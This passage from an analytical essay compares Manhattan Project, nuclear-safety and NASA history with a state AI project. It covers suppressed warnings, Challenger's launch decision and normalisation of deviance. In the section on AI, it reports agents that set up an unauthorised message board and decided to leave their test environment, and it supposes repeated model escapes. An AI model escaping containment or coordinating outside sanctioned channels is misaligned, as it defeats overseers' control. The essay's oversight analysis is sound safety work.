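Work at Los Alamos continued and sped up. CERN Courier notes that few people there asked whether they should go on, although Germany was close to defeat and they knew Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb.

Rotblat left in December 1944. In *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), he explained that Groves had shocked him at a dinner that March by saying that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan and meant to object afterwards. Some feared for their careers.

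Joseph Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that the story is more complicated. Security officers had compiled a dossier that accused Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. Although the accusation was false, he had to leave without telling his colleagues why, so his departure could not prompt a debate among them.

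The government's aims changed less than the scientists' did. Roosevelt had never promised to use the bomb only as a deterrent, and in May 1943 the committee that oversaw the project was already discussing the Japanese fleet as a target. Ending a terrible war was also a serious purpose. Los Alamos is therefore an example of experts joining a project for one reason while the people in charge had another, rather than of a state abandoning its declared goal. Experts in that position may discover the difference only when the work is nearly finished.

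A researcher who joined a state AI project to build a safe superintelligence before China built an unsafe one could be in the same position. If China turned out not to be racing, the project would still have money, staff and a nearly finished model, and its leaders would probably find another reason to continue.

### How far the scientists' warnings travelled

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr got further than any other dissenter. He wanted the Western allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt heard him out and sent him to Winston Churchill, who dismissed the idea. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Ord observes that the plan would have given away little, since Soviet spies were already delivering the secrets.

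In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from many countries. Franck took their report to Washington and left it for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Compton attached a note pointing out that the report said little about the lives a quick end to the war might save. Historians have found no good evidence that Stimson read the report or that Truman saw it.

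Stimson's advisers put the idea of a demonstration to a panel of four scientists, Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. The panel replied on 16 June that it could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war. All four held senior positions in the project, so they were in effect judging an objection to their own work.

Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American effort by drafting Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, collected seventy signatures for a petition dated 17 July. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the terms of surrender had been made public and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh his moral responsibility. Szilard sent it through official channels. Compton passed it to the army, and Groves held it until 1 August, when it went to Stimson's office. Truman was in Europe for the Potsdam conference, and he probably never saw it before the attack on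 Hiroshima on 6 August.

Even if the petition had reached the president promptly, it might not have changed his mind, because most of his advisers wanted to use the bomb. But the petition opposed the plans of the man who controlled its route to the president. Safety staff on an AI project would have the same problem if their warnings had to go through the project's director.

### Civilian control and the hydrogen bomb

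After the war, many of the scientists successfully lobbied against a bill that they thought would leave the army in charge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead moved the nuclear programme to the Atomic Energy Commission, which was run by five civilians and overseen by a joint committee of Congress. The Act also imposed very broad secrecy, which shut out even Britain, America's wartime partner.

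A civilian agency did not necessarily make more cautious decisions. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the Commission's General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, met to consider a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. All eight members present advised against it, and six warned that such a bomb might become a weapon of genocide. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the bomb "an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build one.

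The commissioners agreed with the scientists by three votes to two, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff and leading members of Congress wanted the weapon. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three chief advisers on the question for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead.

This system worked better than the 1945 one. The scientists' advice was clear, and the president knew about it when he rejected it. He may also have been right about the Soviet Union. Soviet physicists were already studying hydrogen bombs, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of stupidity. The United States tested its first true hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in 1955.

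The public had no say in the decision. Bethe, Szilard and two other scientists discussed the weapon on national radio on 26 February, almost four weeks after it was made. David Lilienthal, who had just stepped down as the Commission's chairman, attacked them for it. *The Facts About the Hydrogen Bomb*, by Bethe, Brown and colleagues (1950), prints the broadcast and parts of his criticism. Time reported that Frederick Seitz and Bethe complained that secrecy made it almost impossible for people to learn the full facts. That spring the Commission had 3,000 copies of *Scientific American* burned because of an article by Bethe.

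Oppenheimer's advice was later used against him. In December 1953 the Commission suspended his security clearance, and the charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At a hearing in 1954 the Commission's lawyers questioned him for days about old left-wing associations and lies he had told security officers during the war. The hearing board found him loyal but recommended by two votes to one against restoring his clearance, and the commissioners agreed by four to one.

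The commissioners said they had not counted Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb against him, and he really had lied. But the Commission had known about most of this evidence when it cleared him in 1947. The obvious change since then was that he had made enemies, including Lewis Strauss, who had voted for the crash programme to build the bomb and now chaired the Commission. Other government scientists could infer that giving unwelcome advice was risky. The Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022, long after his death.

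### Agencies that judged their own safety

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. In the mid-1960s its experts updated an earlier study of reactor accidents and found that the worst could kill about 45,000 people. The Commission did not publish the results, which became public only in 1973. Congress passed a law in 1974 that abolished the agency and moved regulation of civilian reactors to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later gave its staff formal ways to dissent.

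That reform left the weapons factories to regulate themselves. Congress set up an outside safety board for them only in 1988, fourteen years later, after a series of contamination scandals. The board is weaker than the regulator the reform created, because it can recommend changes but cannot order them. The factories are the better comparison for a secret AI project.

Secrecy also protected the Commission from embarrassment. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the nuclear programme injected eighteen hospital patients with plutonium to see how the body handled it, usually without telling them what it was. In April 1947 a Commission official ordered staff to withhold documents on human experiments that might turn the public against the agency or lead to lawsuits. The Commission began writing rules on consent that year, but few researchers seem to have heard of them. In 1995 a committee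 appointed by President Clinton reported that the government had sponsored several thousand human radiation experiments over three decades.

The Soviet programme had fewer outside checks and did more damage. Its first plutonium plant, Mayak in the Urals, dumped highly radioactive waste into the Techa River, from which villagers drank. On 29 September 1957 a waste tank at the plant exploded after its cooling system failed. The Kyshtym accident, named after a nearby town, contaminated a long strip of countryside. Officials moved about 10,000 people away, most of them months later, and did not publicly admit the accident until 1989.

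The United States was less open than this contrast suggests. In December 1949 the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State deliberately released a large cloud of radioactive iodine in an experiment on detecting Soviet plants. The public learned of it in 1986, after 37 years, compared with 32 for Kyshtym. The CIA also had reports of the Soviet accident by about 1960 and kept them quiet, perhaps to avoid questions about American plants. The main difference was that once people suspected something, residents near Hanford could demand documents and sue, and American newspapers could investigate. Soviet citizens had almost no such means before the late 1980s.

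### Locks, accidents and luck

No accident with a nuclear weapon has ever caused a nuclear explosion, and nobody is known to have used a weapon without authority. The programmes deserve credit for that, because engineers designed weapons so that a fire or crash would be very unlikely to set off a nuclear explosion, and crews trained constantly. The navy's reactor programme also built a strong safety record.

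The armed forces did not always welcome the precautions. In 1960 members of the congressional joint committee visited NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft, in one case guarded by a single American sentry. They pressed for electronic locks, known as permissive action links, which keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. Many commanders feared the locks would fail or cause delays in a war. President Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe in 1962, but American missile submarines had no comparable device until the late 1990s.

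Installing a lock does not guarantee that people will use it properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the air force kept the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would slow a launch. The air force denied this. Bob Peurifoy, an engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, began pressing in the early 1970s for safer electrical systems in older bombs. The Pentagon kept one of the weapons that worried him most, a short-range missile, on bombers ready for take-off until 1990.

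The Pentagon lists 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode. Parker Jones, a Sandia safety specialist, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, and that an electrical fault during the break-up could plausibly have bypassed the switch.

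Scholars disagree about what such cases mean. Todd La Porte and other researchers who studied "high-reliability" organisations argued that hazardous systems can run very safely if their leaders make safety a priority, provide backups and learn from mistakes. On this view, the switch at Goldsboro was one of several protections, and it worked. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the idea against military archives in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in complicated systems that leave little time to correct errors.

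Sagan had expected nuclear weapons to be an easy case for the optimists, but he found many more near misses than the public knew about. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing a fence, and he raised the alarm. A wiring error set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters, believing war had begun.

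Backups could also create new dangers. In the 1960s the air force kept a B-52 near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that its crew could report whether a loss of contact meant a Soviet attack or a technical fault. One of these bombers crashed near the base in 1968 with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If a bomb had exploded and destroyed the radar, the explosion could have been mistaken for a Soviet attack.

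Simple statistics support some of Sagan's caution. If accidental explosions happened at random at an average rate of 3.7 per cent a year, the chance of seeing none in 81 years would still be about 5 per cent. The absence of accidental explosions since 1945 is good evidence against a rate much above that, but it is consistent with both a rate of 2 per cent and one of nearly zero. Investigations of individual accidents are more informative, and suggest that both good engineering and luck helped prevent explosions.

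### How far the comparison with AI holds

Rebecca Gibbons, who has criticized nuclear analogies, thinks nuclear weapons are much easier than AI to keep safe, secure and under control, which the Pentagon calls surety. Militaries guard nuclear weapons closely and keep them out of circulation, whereas AI companies make money by spreading their models quickly and widely. A state project could keep its models locked up, which would remove part of this difference.

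A government-led project could not make AI passive. The bomb at Goldsboro was not trying to get past its last switch. In the Hugging Face attack, according to Gibbons, OpenAI's agents set up an unauthorised message board, divided themselves into teams and concluded that they had to leave their test environment to complete the task. Locks designed to stop careless or disloyal people may not contain an AI system that is trying to get out.

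Bombs also need scarce material. Ord estimates that separating the right kind of uranium took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, so a country that stole the design still had most of the work to do. The Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb after Fuchs delivered the plans. Someone who stole an AI model's weights would need only chips to run it.

The historian Adam Tooze objects on economic grounds to comparing AI development with the Manhattan Project. In *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026), he cites a remark that winding down the project would not have caused a stock market crash. State technocrats ran the Manhattan Project, while businessmen with large conflicts of interest now run AI development, and Wall Street has financed much of it. A government that took over the AI companies would also take on investors' expectations, and a pause could hurt pensions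 and banks.

An AI project would differ most from the nuclear programme of 1945, because it would start with the kind of special interests that the nuclear programme acquired within a few years. Tooze himself cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about 5.5 trillion dollars on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996, and says that contractors worked hard to keep Washington alarmed to keep the money coming.

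These differences weaken some lessons from the nuclear record and strengthen others.

| Nuclear finding | What is different about AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists could rule out a global catastrophe by calculation | Known physics put a limit on the danger, but no comparable theory exists for superintelligence | No |
| No weapon has exploded by accident | A bomb does not look for ways around its safeguards | Only weakly |
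| Spies got through despite strict secrecy | Stolen weights need no enrichment plant | Yes, and the loss would be worse |
| Secrecy kept overseers and the public in the dark | AI companies have worked more openly, but a classified project might not | Yes, if the project is secret |
| Work continued after its first justification had gone | More money now depends on continuing | Yes, probably more strongly |
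| Leaders held up warnings or punished advisers | Private experts can resign and find other well-paid work | Yes, but less strongly while rival employers exist |
| Agencies were lenient judges of their own safety | The government would depend on company staff for expertise | Yes |

The findings that carry over concern people and institutions rather than the physics of uranium, and most of them appeared in peacetime as well as in war. Because they come largely from one country and one technology, they show what can easily go wrong in a state project but not how likely it is.

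The government has already shown that it may punish a company for limiting how its AI is used. Gibbons reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company lost its Pentagon contract for refusing to drop restrictions connected with autonomous weapons and surveillance, and that courts found the label unlawful. Anthropic could go to court as an independent company with other customers. A safety team inside a classified project would be closer to Oppenheimer's position, because the agency it had criticised could revoke its members' clearances and so end their access to the evidence.

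## What does the space programme record show?

Secrecy explains some of the nuclear programmes' failures, but much less of NASA's record, because NASA is a civilian agency that launches its rockets on live television. In the 1960s it achieved a goal that any voter could understand. It also lost three astronauts in a fire in 1967 and fourteen more in two Space Shuttle accidents. Before each accident, people inside the programme had warned of the danger or seen signs of it.

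### Apollo: a deadline and a fire

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the decade was out. The Soviet Union had put the first man into orbit six weeks earlier. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told NASA's administrator, James Webb, that he was "not that interested in space" and wanted to beat the Russians.

Politics helped decide where the money went. In 1961 NASA chose Houston for its new centre for human spaceflight. A Houston congressman, Albert Thomas, chaired the subcommittee that controlled NASA's budget, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson was a Texan. But Houston was also a reasonable choice, since NASA's site team had ranked it second, behind an air force base in Tampa that the air force then decided to keep. The contract for the crew spacecraft was more contentious. An evaluation board scored the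 Martin Company highest, but NASA's leaders chose North American Aviation, citing its experience with high-speed aircraft. At its peak Apollo employed about 400,000 people, mostly at contractors across the country. The concentrated gains that Olson described helped the programme here, because they gave many members of Congress a reason to keep paying for it.

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in their spacecraft on the launch pad. NASA had classed the test as non-hazardous because the rocket held no fuel. But the cabin was filled with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure and contained a lot of nylon and Velcro, and the hatch opened inwards. A fire broke out, probably from faulty wiring. The rising pressure held the hatch shut, and all three men died.

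NASA had used pure oxygen in its earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft without a fire. In September 1966, a General Electric executive wrote to the manager of the Apollo spacecraft to warn him about the hazard. The manager thought there was enough margin to keep a fire from starting, though he admitted that a fire would cause serious problems. NASA also knew that North American's work was poor. General Samuel Phillips, who ran Apollo, had sharply criticised the company after a review in late 1965, but Webb seemed not to know about the review when senators asked him about it in February 1967.

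NASA then stopped crewed flights for more than twenty months. Engineers fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced most of the flammable material, rerouted the wiring, and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969, five months before the deadline. NASA therefore paused during the race and still won it, but it paused only after three people had died.

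NASA still took a large risk afterwards when it put a crew on the third launch of the giant Saturn V rocket. On the second test, in April 1968, the rocket had shaken violently and two engines had shut down early. Engineers found and fixed the faults, and the next Saturn V carried three men safely around the Moon that December. NASA chose that mission partly because American intelligence thought the Soviet Union might send a crew first.

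### A Shuttle designed to fit a budget

President Nixon approved the Space Shuttle in January 1972, when NASA's budget was shrinking. NASA had wanted a fully reusable vehicle, but the White House budget office limited development spending to a little over 5 billion dollars, about half of what that vehicle would have cost. To justify even the cheaper version, NASA had to promise that the Shuttle would launch nearly all of the government's satellites, so it needed the air force's support.

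The air force wanted the Shuttle to have a cargo bay 18 metres long, lift 29 tonnes, and glide some 2,000 kilometres to one side of its path so that it could return to base after a single orbit. These requirements made the vehicle heavy, with large wings and extensive, fragile heat shielding. To stay within its budget, NASA chose two solid-fuel boosters, which were cheaper to develop than liquid-fuelled ones but could not be shut down once lit. The crew sat beside a large fuel tank instead of above it, so debris from the tank could hit their craft, and for most of the programme they had no means of escape during the climb. The air force never flew the single-orbit mission that had helped determine the size of the wings.

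NASA awarded the booster contract to Thiokol, a company in Utah, in 1973. According to *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the 1986 report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, cost was the selection board's main concern. The board had rated Thiokol last of the four bidders on design and development, but officials decided that the technical weaknesses were easy to correct and that fixing them would not use up the savings. Some people suspected favouritism because NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, had been president of the University of Utah, but the selection documents give price as the reason.

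NASA had also promised frequent flights, and one early plan called for a launch every week. In 1985 it still projected 24 flights a year by 1990, although the nine it flew that year had strained the system, as the commission reported in *Pressures on the System*.

### The O-ring warnings

Each booster was a stack of steel cases, with two rubber O-rings at each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. When the motor lit, the pressure was supposed to push the main ring into the gap and seal it within a fraction of a second. The second ring was a backup. In a 1977 test, Thiokol filled a case with water under high pressure and found that the joint opened slightly when it should have closed.

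Thiokol did not think this mattered much, but engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, disagreed. Leon Ray called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" that October, and in 1978 and 1979 his branch chief sent their superior two memos that Ray had drafted, warning about the joint. The commission found no reply to either. In November 1981 the second Shuttle flight returned with an O-ring that gas had eroded 1.3 millimetres deep. Nobody had expected gas to touch the rings, but NASA and Thiokol responded by raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

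By the end of 1982 Marshall had accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened, and it reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could by itself destroy the vehicle. But most of the paperwork kept the old label, which implied a working backup. The commission reported in *The Silent Safety Program* that NASA also cut its reporting rules in 1983, so Marshall no longer had to tell the programme's managers in Houston about most safety problems. Damage to the main joints, which had appeared on only one of the first nine flights, then became frequent. Nobody plotted the trend, which Marshall's own head of quality later said "jumps off the page at you" once the data are properly assembled.

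After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that an O-ring in a booster's nozzle had probably never sealed. Hot gas had burned 4.3 millimetres into it, compared with a predicted maximum of 1.8, and had reached the backup ring. Marshall imposed a launch constraint, a formal notice that a problem was serious enough to justify not flying. Lawrence Mulloy, its booster manager, then waived the constraint six times in a row, and the officials who approved launches never heard of it. In July, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice president for engineering in a memo that a failed joint could kill the crew.

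### The night before the launch

Challenger was due to launch on the morning of 28 January 1986. The commission reconstructed the previous day from testimony in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*:

- **2:30 p.m.** Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They agreed that this was far outside their experience.
- **5:45 p.m.** On a conference call with Marshall, Thiokol suggested a delay. Marshall's deputy Shuttle manager recommended telling Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole Shuttle programme. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to.
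- **8:45 p.m.** On a larger call, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled", though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that the new limit might delay the launch until April.
- **10:30 p.m.** Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, another engineer, went on arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive told the vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers.
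- **11 p.m.** Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.
- **11:30 p.m.** Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about bad weather where the booster recovery ships were waiting. They did not mention the O-rings.

The next morning Rockwell, which had built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad. NASA's managers did not take this as a clear objection. A joint in the right booster failed, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

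Lund told the commission that he changed his mind because Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the motor would fail, and they could not. Before that evening, Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. Boisjoly also described this reversal. The engineers' evidence was mixed, since one of the flights with soot behind an O-ring had launched at 75°F.

The engineers on the call had compared damaged flights with one another and left out the warm, undamaged flights. Including those flights would have made their case much stronger. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights. All four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had damaged O-rings in the main joints, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250.

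The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer". At the time, NASA was looking into a second supplier for the boosters. The commission was also surprised that witnesses never mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited a safety engineer to the conference call. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of twenty. One of them spent a quarter of his time on Shuttle reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

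### Normalisation of deviance

After years studying the records of the launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. She rejected the usual account, in which they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives under pressure. She called what happened the normalisation of deviance, in which people in an organisation come to accept departures from their own earlier standards as normal because they have seen them several times and nothing terrible has followed. Each decision looks reasonable compared with the one before it, though the latest would alarm an outsider who compared it with the original design.

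Boisjoly's testimony fits her account. He had himself accepted flights with some O-ring erosion, as long as conditions stayed within the range NASA had already flown. NASA's officials took a warning as reassurance. Gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and they called this a "safety factor of three". Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* compares this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. Engineers would call that a failed design, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

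Vaughan's explanation is more worrying for a state AI project than reckless management would be, because replacing the managers would not solve the problem. Suppose a project's models escape their test environments several times without doing lasting harm, and staff patch the hole each time. By the tenth escape, the project may have a routine form for reporting them. Even if its rules still required a pause for anything unexpected, an escape would not trigger one, because staff would have come to expect escapes.

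### What happened to the risk estimates

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a flight was to lose the Shuttle and its crew. Working engineers gave figures near 1 in 100, and managers near 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose one. For the main engines, NASA's management put the risk of failure at 1 in 100,000, while its own engineers at Marshall put it at 1 in 300.

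NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost the vehicle on two of those flights, or about 1 in 68. The table compares the estimates with that record.

| Assumed risk per flight | Chance of no loss in the first 24 flights | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 99.98% | About 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% | 39% |
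| 1 in 68 (the record) | 70% | 59% |

The managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 risk was almost certainly wrong, but the 24 successful flights before Challenger could not have shown this, because they would probably all have succeeded under either estimate. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely in 1981 should still have put the chance that the managers were right at only 56 per cent by January 1986. The damaged O-rings were much better evidence, because a design with so low a risk should not have been producing them.

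NASA officials seem to have based the low figure on how safe the Shuttle had to be. It did not come from the engineers' estimates. A range safety officer had counted nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. He thought great care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that these rockets were uncrewed and that with people aboard the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether managers believed their number or wanted to reassure the government and keep NASA's funding.

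NASA's managers had a reason not to look closely at the risk. If the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, NASA would lose a Shuttle and its crew about every four years at 24 flights a year. It could hardly have told Congress that and also asked for money to fly that often, or invited a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, to join Challenger's crew. People who depend on a plan are poor judges of a risk estimate that would end the plan if it were true. Even the engineers may have been too optimistic. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts recalculated the risk for the earliest flights as about 1 in 9.

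A minister in charge of an AI project would get such figures after they had passed through several levels of management, and would have no record of earlier superintelligences to check them against. He would learn more by asking the engineers who ran the tests for their own estimates, and asking why these differed from the one he was given.

Some parts of NASA worked well. Feynman greatly admired how it checked the Shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested every program as a hostile customer would. It treated any mistake found at that stage as very serious, and had found only about six. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these expensive tests because the software had been so reliable.

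### Columbia

NASA grounded the Shuttle for 32 months after Challenger, redesigned the joint and set up a new safety office. It then flew 87 missions without losing a crew. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The original design rules allowed no debris to hit the orbiter, but foam had come off on most earlier flights, and NASA by then treated the damage as a maintenance job between missions. Engineers asked for military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing. Managers saw no formal need for the pictures and dropped the request. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, and seven more astronauts died.

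The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced the accident to the compromises that had won approval for the Shuttle, and to years of tight budgets and schedule pressure, as *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* reported. The board reasoned that if it named only the broken part or the manager who had made a bad decision, people would fix the part, replace the manager and believe they had solved the problem. It also found that practices from Challenger's time, including "a silent safety program", had returned by 2003, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

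NASA officials objected to the comparison, arguing that since Challenger even junior employees had been able to raise a concern that would stop a launch (Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*). They had a point about launches, but Columbia was already in orbit when its engineers needed help. The engineers had to show that the wing was damaged before they could get the photographs that would have shown whether it was. Thiokol's engineers had been in a similar position.

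The accident count alone does not show whether NASA improved after 1986 and then relapsed. Even if the risk had stayed at 1 in 68 per flight, the chance of 87 straight safe flights would have been about 28 per cent. The board's case rests on documents and interviews, which are fairly convincing. NASA resumed flights in July 2005 with new ways of inspecting the heat shield in orbit, but foam came off the tank again on the first flight. NASA stopped flights for another year, then flew safely until the Shuttle retired in 2011.

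### The Space Launch System: waste without a disaster

The Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket for NASA's Artemis programme to return people to the Moon, is a much clearer case of interest-group influence. The NASA Authorization Act of 2010 ordered the agency to build a large rocket and, "to the extent practicable", to use its existing contracts, workforce and Shuttle parts. These requirements protected jobs in Alabama, Florida, Utah and other states whose senators had helped to write the law, and critics called the rocket the Senate Launch System. Congress wanted it ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022.

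In March 2022, NASA's inspector general, Paul Martin, told Congress that each of the first four Artemis launches would cost $4.1 billion, including the crew capsule and ground equipment. He called the figure unsustainable. In 2025 the White House proposed retiring the Artemis rocket after its third flight, but Congress funded rockets for the fourth and fifth missions.

The rocket has worked, though. On 1 April 2026 it sent four astronauts on a trip around the Moon. By then NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, had cancelled a larger version, and work stopped on its launch tower, which had already cost more than a billion dollars (Tribou, in *As Artemis II heads to moon, work gets going on Artemis III*). The next mission, Artemis III, was meant to land on the Moon. Because the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building have been late, it will instead practise docking with one or both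 in Earth orbit, according to *NASA's Artemis 3 rocket is taking shape for 2027 launch* (2026).

By November 2026, engineers in Florida had joined the rocket's core stage to its boosters. Infobae's *La NASA acelera los preparativos para volver a la Luna* (2026) gave a launch date of mid-2027. But Isaacman had told the House in April that both companies were aiming for late 2027, according to Texas Public Radio's *NASA’s Artemis III rocket, slated for 2027 mission* (2026). The first landing is planned for 2028.

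The SLS is good evidence that contractors and their allies in Congress can keep an expensive programme alive, but poor evidence that they make a programme dangerous. Their influence may have improved safety, because the rocket uses engines that had flown on the Shuttle for decades. It may also have reduced safety, because a rocket that costs billions per launch flies rarely, which gives engineers few chances to find faults and ground crews little practice. More than three years passed between the first two SLS flights, and NASA now wants at least one launch a year.

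The most serious safety question so far had little to do with lobbying and arose from the uncrewed flight in 2022, when the capsule's heat shield lost material in ways nobody had predicted. NASA investigated for two years, kept the same kind of shield for the crewed flight and changed the re-entry path to reduce the stress on it. The crew came home safely. That could show that NASA now studies its anomalies properly, or it could be another success like those that reassured people before Challenger.

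The lobbying theory only partly explains the Shuttle accidents. Thiokol's fear of upsetting its customer did affect a safety decision. But the budget office, which wanted to spend less, shaped the design at least as much as any contractor that wanted NASA to spend more. The pressure to launch came largely from NASA's own promises. Keeping every lobbyist out of a state AI project would therefore not remove the risks from tight budgets and public deadlines.

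### Is Apollo a better model for AI than the Manhattan Project?

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025), published on the legal and security site Lawfare, argued that Apollo is a better model for an AGI project than the Manhattan Project. It responded to a congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They estimated that both programmes cost about 0.4 per cent of national income a year, which would now be about 100 billion dollars. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and devoted to a single weapon, while Apollo was public and civilian, and produced technology that many industries used.

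Chessen and Martell gave three main reasons for preferring Apollo. People will not adopt a technology they distrust, and a secret military project would make them distrust AI, much as nuclear power suffered from its association with the bomb. Secrecy would also concentrate power in a few hands and encourage a race with China that the United States could lose, because China can build power stations and data centres very quickly. Chessen and Martell think it is a mistake to treat AGI as a "wonder weapon" whose mere existence brings victory. They expect it to be a general-purpose technology that will most benefit the country that uses it across its whole economy. Their programme would therefore pay for education, energy, shared data, research into neglected approaches and work on safety, along with diplomacy to keep the rivalry with China from escalating.

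Openness helped NASA learn. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, questioned managers in public and published its report less than five months after the accident. Outsiders could read the memos and check the arithmetic. A secret project might have withheld the same evidence for years, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its reactor study. But openness to the public did not get the O-ring warnings to the people who approved the launch, so a project could publish a great deal while its own decision-makers still lacked important safety warnings.

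Apollo is also an odd model for avoiding a race, since Kennedy started it to win one. Its purpose was peaceful, and the Soviet Union risked little more than embarrassment by losing. China would have more to fear from an American superintelligence, even one widely used in schools and hospitals. This difference matters much less if Chessen and Martell are right that AGI will resemble electricity more than a weapon. But if an intelligence explosion could give one country a decisive advantage, calling the project a moonshot would not reassure the others.

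Their proposal also lacks the single, clear goal that made Apollo manageable. Everyone would know when NASA had landed people on the Moon. A programme for education, energy, data, research and health care has no equivalent goal, and would give contractors and legislators many more ways to claim a share. It might be wasteful in the way the SLS has been, though perhaps worth the money.

The biggest difference is what happens when something goes wrong. A spacecraft accident is obvious within seconds and kills the people aboard, who know they are taking a risk. The three American accidents killed seventeen astronauts, and after each one NASA could examine the wreckage, change the design and try again. The public saw what the engineers' estimate had implied only after two Shuttles were lost. For a singularity project, a 1 in 68 risk of killing everyone would mean about 118 million expected deaths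 in a world of 8 billion people, and nobody would be left to investigate such a failure.

A project could still learn a lot from smaller AI accidents if it stopped to study them. NASA could suspend crewed launches for more than 20 months after the Apollo fire, 32 after Challenger and nearly 30 after Columbia, because it could still reach its goals after a delay and no rival could do the United States serious harm in the meantime. The director of an AI project who asked for a 32-month pause would have to persuade a government that believed China was a year behind and could take the lead during the pause.

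## Could a president, an agency or a small group take the project over?

Seizing the project means gaining control of the AI that nobody else can take back, and then using the AI to stay in charge. An elected government is supposed to have influence over the project, which differs from seizure because other people can still reverse the government's decisions. For example, a president who refuses a director's request for a pause may be making a terrible decision, but Congress can cut off the project's money, a court can hear a challenge, and voters can elect someone else.

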